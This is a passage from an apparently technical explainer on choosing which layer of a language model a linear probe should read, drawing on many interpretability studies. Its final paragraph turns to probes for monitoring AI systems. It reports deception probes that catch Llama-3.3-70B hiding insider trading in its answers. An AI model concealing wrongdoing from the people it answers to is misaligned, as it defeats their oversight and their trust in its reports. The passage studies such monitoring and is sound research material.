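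For the 0.5B model, that is 84 fewer misranked pairs per thousand. The 72B model has only 18 fewer, but even that looks substantial next to the half point of accuracy gained by reading a middle layer on the text benchmarks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC and accuracy are different scales and these gains are for the best layer instead of a fixed one. Still, the AUROC gains show that the choice of layer can matter even with 100,000 training examples.

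Moving the probe from the last layer to the best one reduces error about five times as much in the smallest model as in the largest. Error also falls by a similar factor between those models, so the smaller reduction doesn't mean that the layer matters less in large models. Wu and Wei's results with a million labels imply an error of about 0.26 for the single-layer probe on the 0.5B model and 0.06 on the 72B. If the errors at the best layers were similar with 100,000 labels, moving there from the last layer removed roughly a quarter of the error in both models.

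Someone ranking a few hundred documents with a 72B model may not notice an AUROC gain of 0.018. But for a monitor that screens millions of messages, a quarter fewer ranking errors could greatly reduce the amount of human review. The number of false alarms at a particular cut-off can't be predicted from AUROC alone.

The trend also differs from the one on text classification, where the gain from the best layer grew with model size in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Both trends may be right for their tasks, but the difference makes it hard to predict from size alone how much a new model will gain from a layer sweep.

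### Family or task

Two rows of the table can differ for reasons other than the model. The results for Qwen2.5-7B (68%) and Llama 3 (50%), for instance, also differ in the task, the token position, the amount of training data and the vector the probe reads. Isolating the effect of model family requires comparing results from the same procedure.

Odonnat and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence for a real family difference. The gap between Qwen3 and the other two families is about 20 percentage points of depth, or seven layers in a 36-layer model. The task and pooling were the same for every model, so they can't explain the gap.

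However, the nine models from three families are not independent cases. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning the 8B model (removing parts of it) and training what was left to imitate larger Llama models. Their best depths may agree because both came from the 8B model. The families also differ in several ways at once, including their training data, vocabularies and some details of their layers. Gemma 3, for example, normalizes the outputs of attention and the feedforward network as well as their inputs. The comparison is evidence that these particular families differ in best depth, but it does not identify the cause.

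Results agree more closely for Qwen3-8B than for any other model. Mrykhin and Malykh found a median best layer of 25 out of 36, Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24, and a depth of 70% in Odonnat and colleagues' comparison corresponds to about layer 25. These results cover factual questions, mathematics and text classification, and come from different token positions. The best layer for truth in Qwen2.5-7B is at a similar relative depth. A layer about two-thirds of the way up therefore seems a sound first guess for Qwen models of this size.

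The agreement may not hold for a single task, because each of these figures summarizes several tasks or a long set of mathematics problems. In Mrykhin and Malykh's results, switching from TriviaQA to MedQA moved the median relative depth from 58% to 83% before the answer and from 68% to 89% after it. These shifts of 21 to 25 points are at least as large as the gap between Qwen3 and Llama 3, and larger than the range across the seven Qwen2.5 sizes. Choosing a layer based on results from a different task can therefore cause a larger error than choosing one based on results from a different model family.

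The token position mattered less. Switching between reading before and after the answer didn't change the median layer for the 0.6B and 8B models, and moved it by four layers for the 32B model. This comparison covers only two single-token positions near the answer, so it doesn't show what would happen with an average over the whole text.

### Noise near a flat peak

The best layer is the one with the highest score, and which layer that is can be very uncertain even when the scores are fairly precise. In the bank's invented sweep, another sample of emails could easily have put layer 16 or 24 first instead of layer 20. The best relative depth would then have been 50% or 75% for the same model and task, a larger difference than the one between families.

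Some of the variation in the table probably arises this way. Mrykhin and Malykh chose the layer for their linear probe using 1,000 validation examples per dataset. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 from 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.015. The difference in AUROC between two neighbouring layers has a smaller standard error, since both probes score the same examples and tend to make the same mistakes, but the true difference may also be tiny.

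Wu and Wei's main test set has 36,000 examples, which would give an AUROC of 0.9 a sampling error of about 0.002 if the examples were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the statements come in pairs and cover only 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties. A different choice of facts might therefore move the peak by more than the size of the test set suggests. The layer sweep gives one best layer per model without a margin of error, so a one-layer difference, such as 64% depth for the 1.5B model and 68% for the 7B, shouldn't count as a finding.

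It is more useful to know how much accuracy a probe loses by missing the best layer than to know exactly where that layer is. In Odonnat and colleagues' comparison, reading every model at 60% of its depth lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points relative to the best layer and vector for each model, even though the larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models peak several layers earlier, near 50%. The difference between families may therefore be real but have little effect on the average probe. It could matter more for a single task, where accuracy may vary more between layers.

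The result for Qwen2.5 is similar when measured in layers. At every size, the best layer is within two layers of 60%, 70% or 80% depth, which are three of the depths Wu and Wei tried in their main experiments. Someone with a new Qwen model could fit three probes instead of 80 and probably lose little, though they would have to check the error at those nearby layers to confirm this.

### Base models and assistants

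A comparison between families can also mix up the effect of the model with the effect of post-training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and feedback about its answers. In Odonnat and colleagues' comparison, the Qwen3 models had been post-trained, while the Gemma 3 models were base models. If post-training moves the best layer upwards, it could account for part of the gap between those two families.

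Wu and Wei found that post-training can change the score a lot. They trained the same single-layer probe on all seven Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the assistant versions of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, the probe's error on true and false statements was 13% to 40% lower than on the matching base models. The improvement was similar but smaller for the 7B and 32B OLMo-3 models from the Allen Institute for AI. With a million labels, most of that improvement was already present after the first stage of post-training.

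A better score alone doesn't show whether the best layer has moved, because the error could have fallen by the same amount at every layer. The best layer is at a similar depth in the base Qwen2.5-7B model (68%) and the post-trained Qwen3-8B model (64–69%), which is some reason to doubt that post-training moves it far. But these are different models on different tasks, and a proper test would sweep the layers of a base model and its own post-trained version with the same data.

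Until such a test covers the model in question, fitting a few new probes is safer than reusing a layer number from another model. If probes are fitted at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the depth, at least one of these layers would be within about five percentage points of each best depth in the table, for both base models and assistants.

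## Why the last layers turn towards the next token

In all seven Qwen2.5 models, the error on true and false statements rose again between the best layer and the last, so truth becomes harder to read near the top of these models. The usual explanation is that the last layers prepare the next-token prediction and lose information that prediction doesn't need. Part of this explanation follows from how a transformer works, but the rest is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

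### What reads each hidden state

Suppose an email to the bank contains "You charged me twice. Please refund the fee." In a 32-layer model, the hidden state at "twice" after layer 12 has two uses. The remaining 20 layers turn it into a prediction of the token after "twice". Attention in those layers also carries information from it to later positions, so the state at "refund" can reflect the double charge. Towards the top, fewer layers remain to carry information to later positions. Attention in layer 32 can still read the state after layer 31, but the state after layer 32 goes only to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, which turn it into scores for the next token.

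The training signal divides in the same way. Let $c_t$ be the loss for predicting the token after position $t$, and $J$ the sum of these losses over the text. A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects $J$ through two terms:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>t}\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}}_{\text{state}}$$

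Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, derive this split for the model's weights and describe every hidden state as serving both purposes. For the last state, however, the second term is zero, because that state affects no later position. Training therefore rewards it for containing "this is a complaint" only as far as that helps to predict the next token. (Some properties do help, and these can stay readable or even become easier to read near the top.)

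Information stays in the residual stream until a layer cancels it, even if keeping it doesn't improve the predictions. In the last state, this leftover information can make the predictions worse. The unembedding matrix multiplies the whole vector and has far more rows than the vector has dimensions, for example 50,000 rows for 768 dimensions in a small model. Almost anything left in the vector will shift the scores of some tokens, although the shift may be tiny in some directions. Training can therefore lower the loss by cancelling the leftover information or moving it to directions that barely affect the scores.

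If the two uses compete for the same vector, separating them should improve the model. Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting a placeholder after each input token and having the model make its prediction there, which left the states at the input tokens free to hold information for later positions. In five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the loss on unseen text fell by 0.042 to 0.068 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Some of this gain could come from the placeholders nearly doubling the computation. A control model with the same extra computation but no separation also improved, and the separated model beat it by only about 0.02 nats, so the competition seems to be real but modest.

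### Information across the text and at one token

Alain and Bengio's point that a layer can't add information also holds for a transformer, as long as all positions are taken together. If $H_\ell$ stands for the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$, and $Y$ for the label, then

$$I(Y; H_\ell) \le I(Y; H_{\ell-1})$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about the other. An ideal reader with access to every token's embedding would gain nothing from the later layers. But a linear probe usually sees only one position, where attention can make the information rise even while the total falls.

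The form of the information can also change. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they agree. The two numbers determine the label, but no linear probe can get all four combinations right. If a feedforward network adds their product to the state as a third number, a linear probe can get every case right from that number alone. Later layers can instead make a property harder to read, so a falling probe score doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

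### How a late update can hide a property

Suppose that complaints have an average value of +1 along some direction of the hidden state and other messages −1, and that the values in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal numbers of both, the best cut-off is 0. A message lands on the wrong side only if it lies more than two standard deviations from its group's average in that direction, so the accuracy is

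$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(2) = 97.7\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A late layer now adds an update. Along the same direction, the update averages zero, has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent of whether the message is a complaint. Independent variances add up, so the new standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} = 2.06$, and the accuracy falls to

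$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2.06}\right) = \Phi(0.485) \approx 69\%$$

The update makes the two groups overlap more, which lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.75, but it leaves their averages at +1 and −1.

The update a transformer adds is determined by the text, not random. For example, it can reflect how strongly the model expects "the" to come next. It acts as noise for this probe because it varies from message to message for reasons unrelated to complaints.

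A linear probe can recover lost accuracy if other directions predict the added part. In the simplest case, the update writes the same number along a second direction that is otherwise empty. The probe then subtracts the second value from the first, which brings its accuracy back to 97.7%. If the second direction also has its own variation, with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe subtracts 0.8 times the second value. This leaves a standard deviation of 1.02 around each group's average and gives an accuracy of about 84%.

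Next-token updates probably leave such traces, because the vector a layer adds to raise the probability of "the" is unlikely to point exactly along the complaint direction. But the probe has to learn the correction from its training data, and it may need many examples if the late updates vary along hundreds of directions.

If a layer subtracts 1 from every complaint and adds 1 to every other message along this direction, the two groups end up with the same average. No linear probe can then separate the groups unless another direction holds a copy of the difference.

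### A transformer split into two streams

*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that predicting the next token makes other information harder to read. Kim trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 billion tokens of web text and fitted linear probes for the next token and the previous token at every layer. The previous token is a good test case because it is useful context that the model doesn't have to output.

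The previous-token probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, the last layer. The geometric average of the probability it gave the right token fell from 11.5% to 1.9%. A baseline that uses only the current token has a loss of 5.24, so the probe's advantage over that baseline at layer 12 was about 40% of what it was at layer 10.

Kim also built a model called Sequential, which splits the two jobs between two 12-layer stacks with separate weights. The state stack processes the text but never makes a prediction. The prediction stack starts from its own embedding of the current token, and each of its layers attends to the state stack's final output. The table shows the probes' losses at the last layer of each stream, and includes the placeholder design of Monea and colleagues, which Kim also trained.

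| Model and stream | Loss on previous token | Loss on next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Sequential, state | 2.03 | about 4.8–5.1 |
| Sequential, prediction | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Placeholder design, state | 2.70 | 5.35 |
| Placeholder design, prediction | 4.29 | 3.61 |
| Baseline: current token only | 5.24 | 5.24 |

A probe can read the previous token from the state streams all the way up to the last layer, but these streams predict the next token hardly better than the baseline. The prediction streams do clearly better than the baseline on the next token, while the previous token becomes hard to read by the last layer. The last layer of the ordinary transformer looks much more like a prediction stream than a state stream.

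Sequential with two stacks of six layers had a loss of 1.95 at the end of its state stack, which is just as good as the version with two stacks of 12. The smaller version has the same number of parameters as the ordinary transformer, while the larger one has twice as many (not counting the vocabulary tables), so the extra parameters don't seem to explain why Sequential retained more.

Keeping the previous token in the state stack can help a model continue a repeated phrase. The model can find an earlier position whose previous token matches the current one and copy the token at that position. Kim disabled the three state heads that attended most to the previous token. Loss on tokens that Sequential could have copied this way rose by 0.137 nats, compared with 0.010 when control heads were disabled. A property that no later computation uses might also fade from a state stream.

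The placeholder design helps to separate two possible causes. No part of that model reads the output of its last state layer, so training doesn't reward keeping information there. Even so, the previous-token loss there is 2.70, well below the ordinary transformer's 3.98. Information therefore doesn't seem to fade just because nothing reads it, and most of the damage probably comes from the updates that build the prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the placeholder design uses the same weights for both streams, and its two training runs differed by about 0.6 nats on this measure.

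These models are small, with 92 million parameters in the ordinary transformer, and "which token came before" is a much simpler property than truth. Kim repeated the state-stream result in a 327-million-parameter Sequential model, but most layer sweeps use much larger models. Linear probes also can't distinguish a layer that cancels the previous token from one that obscures it with other variation.

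It is also hard to predict where the jump would come in a larger model. In the 12-layer transformer, it came in the last two layers, or the top 17%. In a 32-layer model, that would mean about the last five layers if the jump scales with depth, and the last two if it doesn't. In several Qwen2.5 models, the best layer for truth is at 64–70% of the depth, which is lower than either figure would suggest.

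Next-token information can appear long before the last layer. The logit lens reveals it by applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's state. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the lens to GPT-2 processing a sentence about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The correct next token typically ranked first from around the middle layers onward, and later layers raised its probability. This result comes from only one sentence, but if Kim's transformer behaves similarly, its residual stream carries both the prediction and the previous token for several layers before the previous token becomes hard to read.

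### Token identity fades more than once

If next-token prediction were the only reason information fades, a probe for the current token should do well in the early and middle layers and worse towards the top. Rizwan and colleagues trained such probes on Wikipedia text at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Their probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant vector and compares the result with the model's input embeddings, so it measures how well a linear map can recover the current token.

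Recovery was very good in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, partly better after that, and worse again near the end. The next-token explanation predicts the final decline, which Rizwan and colleagues attribute to the growing influence of the training objective. That explanation can't account for the low point in the middle. A state at mid-depth still has many layers of attention above it, and if representations only moved steadily from the current token to the next one, recovery wouldn't improve again after the middle.

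Some of the earlier loss comes from combining tokens into words and names. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the three tokens before it and the one after it. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word that the tokenizer had split into pieces, the probes' accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens fell quickly in the early layers. There was no such drop at other positions. Their score for detecting this effect compares layer 1 with layer 9 of these 32-layer models, well before the layers that finish the prediction.

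They suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of the film. This loss could help someone probing for meaning, because the piece "astern" is of little use to a classifier, whereas the whole word "northeastern" may matter a lot. So a falling token-identity curve isn't evidence that a layer is bad for other probes, and these early losses need a different explanation from the late loss in Kim's transformer.

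### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of middle layers by what happens in the middle of the model as well as at its end. They argue that these layers compress the text, which removes low-level detail and leaves what is useful for other tasks. To measure compression, they put the hidden states of a text's tokens into the rows of a matrix $Z$ and calculate a matrix entropy:

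$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\left(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i(ZZ^\top)}{\text{tr}(ZZ^\top)}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, and $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. They typically use the limit $\alpha \to 1$, where the formula becomes the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

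With four directions of equal weight, for example, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one direction has 97% of the total weight and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Low entropy means that the token vectors lie mostly along a few directions.

In Pythia-410M, a decoder, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. In BERT, where each token can use the text on both sides, it stays high throughout. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to a billion parameters, and it deepened in Pythia-410M during training. Skean and colleagues take this as evidence that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next token from left to right, makes the model discard detail in its middle layers.

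Mamba is a problem for this interpretation because it is also autoregressive but may not show the same dip. In the text, Skean and colleagues describe its curves as flatter and more uniform than Pythia's, but in the caption of the corresponding plot they group it with Pythia as a model with pronounced changes. If the text is right, autoregressive training alone doesn't produce the dip, and the transformer architecture must play a part.

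The entropy can also drop even if the model hasn't compressed the text's content. For example, 100 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, have an entropy of log 100, or 4.6. Making one of them 100 times as long lowers the entropy to 0.1, although the other 99 haven't changed. Skean and colleagues found that the dip was strong in the residual stream but mild in the outputs of attention and the feedforward network before the model adds them to the stream. One or two very long vectors that persist in the stream would produce this pattern, and so would gradual filtering of the text.

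The strongest evidence against the compression account comes from Rizwan and colleagues, who compared each layer's entropy with its benchmark scores. They also found that entropy dips, but scores for classification and sentence similarity were weak around its lowest point and recovered only after entropy had started to rise. Scores also sagged in the middle of a model with bidirectional attention, even though its entropy stayed roughly constant. Lower entropy therefore doesn't guarantee a good layer, and scores seem able to dip without it.

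Within Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found strong correlations between their layer measures and task scores. But almost any two quantities that change smoothly over 24 layers will be related in some way, so this is weak evidence of cause. And even if compression explained why scores rise towards the middle layers, their decline in the last layers would still need a separate explanation.

### Image models and the role of the training objective

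Skean and colleagues tested whether autoregressive training is the cause by probing five image transformers, trained with different objectives, at every layer for the labels of ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Four were not autoregressive: ViT learns from labelled images, BEiT and MAE reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and DINOv2 learns to represent altered versions of an image similarly. In all four, accuracy rose until the last layers. In the fifth, AIM, which predicts each patch of an image from the patches before it, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers, and entropy dipped there too, as in Pythia. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training is the main cause, whatever the type of data.

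The comparison is small, with one autoregressive model and four others, and the models also differ in their training data. The choice of test matters even more, because ViT was trained to classify photographs, so a high score at its last layer is no more surprising than it was for Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50.

Odonnat and colleagues ran more varied tests on 18 image datasets and 15 models from the ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 families. On Quickdraw, which contains simple line drawings, intermediate layers clearly beat the last one in all four families. Three of these families are not autoregressive, so intermediate peaks do not require autoregressive training. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, the gains were small for every family.

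In models with 307 million parameters, choosing the best layer and the best vector within it for each dataset gained 4.4 points on average in ViT, 2.4 in DINOv2, 1.7 in DINOv3 and 1.8 in AIMv2. AIMv2, the autoregressive family, gained less than ViT and DINOv2. This isn't a fair test of Skean and colleagues' claim, however, because a separate decoder in AIMv2 generates the image patches and text, and Odonnat and colleagues probed only the image encoder that feeds it. The encoder's last layer doesn't make the prediction itself, so the argument based on what reads each state gives no reason to expect that layer to specialize.

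Across the 18 datasets, the gain from the best choice of layer rose with difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation follows from defining difficulty as the average error at the last layer, since there is almost nothing to gain when the last layer is already 99% correct.

A second test partly avoids this problem. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer to probe moved earlier. The labels and models stayed the same, so a mismatch between the probe's task and the training objective can't fully explain the shift. Late layers seem to be tuned to the kind of images in the training data as well as to the training task.

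Older work on networks trained for a single task describes a similar process. In neural collapse, the last layers pull all examples of a class towards the class average. In the tunnel effect, later layers compress classes that are already linearly separable, and do worse on unfamiliar data because of it. Odonnat and colleagues cite both as possible explanations. If something similar happens in a language model, the classes would be next tokens. The representations of a complaint and a thank-you note that both end in "Kind regards" would move closer together in the last layers because the same token is likely to follow.

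The clearest result comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Odonnat and colleagues, who probed every layer of a 12-layer ViT with 86 million parameters on four datasets: flower photographs, CIFAR-10, and two heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on the first two, while intermediate layers had a growing advantage on the corrupted images. They then fine-tuned the whole model on each dataset's own labels and probed every layer again. Accuracy now rose steadily towards the last layers on all four datasets.

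Both sweeps used the same architecture, so a transformer's depth doesn't force its last layer to be worse. The last layer became the best place to read the labels once the model had been fine-tuned to output them there. This result supports the explanation based on the objective over one that ties intermediate peaks to autoregressive training as such. Next-token prediction would then be one case of a more general rule that the last layers are specialized for whatever the model last learned to output, on the data it learned from. Fine-tuning changed both the task and the kind of images, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

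Odonnat and colleagues' method might exaggerate the intermediate peaks in ViT. They average the states of the image patches and leave out a special token, but the original model's classifier uses only that token's final state. The peaks disappeared after fine-tuning, though, so this difference can't explain them if the fine-tuned classifier uses the same token.

Evidence of this kind is weaker for language models. In the paraphrase test of Rizwan and colleagues, base models and their assistant versions scored almost the same up to about the middle layers. Above that, the assistant versions improved faster. So further training mainly changed the upper half, as the objective-based explanation predicts. But even the text-embedding models, whose training rewards a good representation of meaning at the output, didn't reliably score best at the last layer.

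The cause matters when the bank decides whether to fine-tune the language model. Fine-tuning the whole model to recognize complaints makes the last layer a reasonable place to read them. If the bank leaves the model unchanged, it has no such reason to prefer the last layer, unless recognizing a complaint also helps the model predict the next token.

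## How the best layer depends on the property read and on the test data

Checking a sum takes a model more computation than recalling which country Paris is in, so there is little reason to expect the same layer to be best for both. If the bank copied its layer from a published truth probe, it would be assuming that complaints become readable at the same depth as facts, and that a layer that scores well on familiar messages will also do well on unfamiliar ones. The second assumption can fail badly.

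### Simple facts early, counting and arithmetic late

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate correct statements from incorrect ones in nine tasks of varying difficulty. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The probes read the hidden state at each statement's final full stop. For each task and layer, they trained a probe on 700 to 1,400 statements and tested it on 300 to 600 others from the same task.

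| Task | Example | Where correctness becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting in a list of two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
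| Counting in a list of five or six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers |
| One, two or three arithmetic operations | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |

The probes for the first four tasks were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. At layer 12, the probes already did well on single facts, but the probe for single arithmetic operations had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

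Counting in a list of two cities belongs with the simple facts because the model doesn't need to count. It can check each city separately, as it would for two facts joined by "and". With a third city, this shortcut no longer works, and the probe's AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. Longer statements are also harder in these tasks, so length could explain some of the results, but the need to count is a more likely cause of the drop because one extra city adds very little text.

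The prompt can also change which layer is best. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement, correctness became readable at a later layer in some tasks, most clearly for lists of two cities. A layer chosen by a sweep with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

These results are compatible with the Qwen2.5 sweep, in which truth was easiest to read at 64–80% of the depth, because the test data differed in difficulty. The facts about cities are so easy that the probe is nearly perfect from layer 4 and can hardly improve after that. Wu and Wei's statements, many of them about less famous people, left errors even at the best layer, so accuracy could keep rising over more layers. A sweep on easy data can show where a probe first does well, but not which later layer would be best on harder examples.

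### One property at two depths

A property can also become readable twice. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using spelling prompts such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. Linear probes read the prompt's final token at 12 evenly spaced depths to predict the answer, and were tested on words that were not in their training data.

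A probe could do fairly well on this task without information about the order of the letters. Acharya and colleagues therefore also trained predictors that were given only a word's length and the letters it contains. The best of these predicts the last letter correctly 55% of the time.

In every model, the probes' accuracy on the last letter has a local peak at about 10% of the depth. Accuracy in the first quarter of the network averages 75% and doesn't depend on the model's size. It rises again past the halfway point, and rises much further in larger models. When the layer was chosen on one set of words and the probe was scored on another, accuracy reached about 80% in Qwen3-0.6B and 98% in phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

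Acharya and colleagues measured what the question itself contributes by comparing each prompt with a sentence that mentions the same word but contains no question. The question's contribution grew by 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters in the upper half of the network, but didn't grow in the first quarter. Three other tasks, such as naming a word's most frequent letter, showed the same pattern, with gains of 9 to 20 points in the upper half.

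The early bump plausibly comes from attention copying the spelling from the word to the end of the prompt, a few tokens later. This doesn't take many layers, because the embeddings of the word's tokens already hold most of the information about its last letter that a probe can find there. The late signal depends much more on the question. Asking about a different feature of the spelling added only 8% of the total effect for the last letter to the effect of any prompt that calls for an answer. It is unclear whether the late layers compute the answer, combine information from several tokens or just put it in a form that a linear probe can read.

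This makes it risky to use the same relative depth for models of different sizes. In small models, the selection procedure can pick one of the first few layers because the signal in later layers is weak. In a large model, a probe on those early layers would miss most of what it could read elsewhere.

### Properties that stay readable near the top

For some properties, probe accuracy does not peak in the middle layers. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still has to write before its answer ends. Most of their probes read all the layers joined together, but they also tested probes on single layers of Qwen3-4B, using school mathematics problems. The average error was high in the early layers and fell mainly in the middle third. In the upper third it levelled off at around 80 tokens and did not rise again towards the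 last layer.

For this property, a probe at mid-depth would do worse than one near the top, because the error is still falling at mid-depth. This fits the idea that the last layers keep what helps to predict the next token. The marker that ends an answer is itself a token, so representing in the last state that the answer is about to end helps to predict it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because whether 150 or 200 tokens remain should hardly affect the next one.

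The sweep covers only one model and one dataset. Merzouk and colleagues cite Shahout and colleagues, who predicted remaining length with a nonlinear classifier and found layers 8 to 15 the most informative. The best depth may depend on the model and the type of probe, even for a single property.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses probes to classify text by the kind of thinking it calls for, on a scale from recalling facts to creating something new. In all the models tested, accuracy rises with depth and then stays high.

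Speech gives a contrasting result in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), which studies Gemma-4-12B, a model that accepts sound as input. Acoustic properties such as pitch become readable in early layers. Probes for individual speech sounds, such as the "b" in "bat", peak later but still in the lower half of the network. Their F1 score, averaged over the classes (maximum 1), then falls to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48, the last layer. Pitch fades more slowly, with a probe still explaining 46% of its variation at layer 24 and 24% at layer 48. The model presumably uses the individual sounds mainly to work out the words, and makes little use of them after that.

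### Layers that tie on familiar data

A layer sweep can't rank layers that all have perfect scores. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), small nonlinear probes on Llama-3.1-8B did best at layers 14, 15 and 17 on three benchmarks of false or unsupported statements. On a fourth, synthetic benchmark, several late layers had an AUROC of 1.000, and the choice of layer 28 as the best was arbitrary. Its distance from the best layers on the other benchmarks therefore means little.

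Picking arbitrarily among tied layers can be a mistake, because layers that perform equally well on one kind of statement can perform very differently on another. In an experiment by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly as well.

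An AUROC near 0 shows that the probe responds strongly to something other than truth. A likely candidate is whether the city is in the country named. A correct pairing makes a plain statement true but a negated one false, so a probe that detects correct pairings would be right on plain statements and wrong on negated ones.

Two directions in the residual stream make this more precise. The general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity direction separates them in plain statements but reverses the order in negated ones. (Polarity is the grammatical term for whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.) Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified model, the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is

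$$h = g\,t\,u_G + q\,t\,p\,u_P$$

where $u_G$ is the general direction, $u_P$ is the polarity direction, and $g$ and $q$ are their strengths. The product $tp$ is +1 exactly when the city lies in the country named, so $u_P$ tracks matching pairs.

For plain statements $p$ is always 1, and the two directions give the same answer. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other, so the probe uses both in proportion to their strengths. If the directions are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, its average scores are proportional to

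$$\text{plain: } t\,(g^2 + q^2), \qquad \text{negated: } t\,(g^2 - q^2)$$

The score always has the right sign for plain statements, but it has the wrong sign for negated statements whenever the polarity direction is the stronger of the two.

Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the variation related to truth each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Polarity direction | General truth direction |
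|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, the general direction explains more than the polarity direction. If we substitute these shares for $q^2$ and $g^2$, the average score for a true negated statement is about −0.28 at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and positive by layer 16. The simplified model therefore predicts a reversed ranking at layer 7, a chance-level ranking at layer 12 and a correct ranking by layer 16, which is consistent with the probes' results.

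Bürger and colleagues introduced the two directions in a 2024 paper and described truth as lying in the plane these directions span. They analyzed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that this layer happens to fall in the middle of a transition, and that language models do not generally represent truth in two dimensions.

Choosing a later layer solves the problem with negation but not every transfer problem. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting in lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82 at the same layer, so that layer did contain the information. The first probe had learned something that doesn't carry over to longer lists, probably because the model can handle two cities without counting.

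A probe that memorizes words can show the same kind of early peak. In an early version of their experiment, Acharya and colleagues drew their examples from only about 100 words and split them at random, so the same words could appear in both training and test data. A probe on Qwen3-8B for the most frequent letter reached its peak accuracy, 100%, at layer 2. When the test words were new, accuracy was 36%, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. With a pool of 6,000 words and new words in the test, accuracy was 85%. These versions also differed in the number of examples and the layers tried, so memorization may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. Still, the perfect score at layer 2 clearly didn't mean that this layer was the best place to read the property.

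### Two deception probes at early and later layers

The two examples above use simple tasks, but the problem also affects probes proposed for monitoring AI systems. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for detecting deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B, for example when the model hides insider trading. They still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

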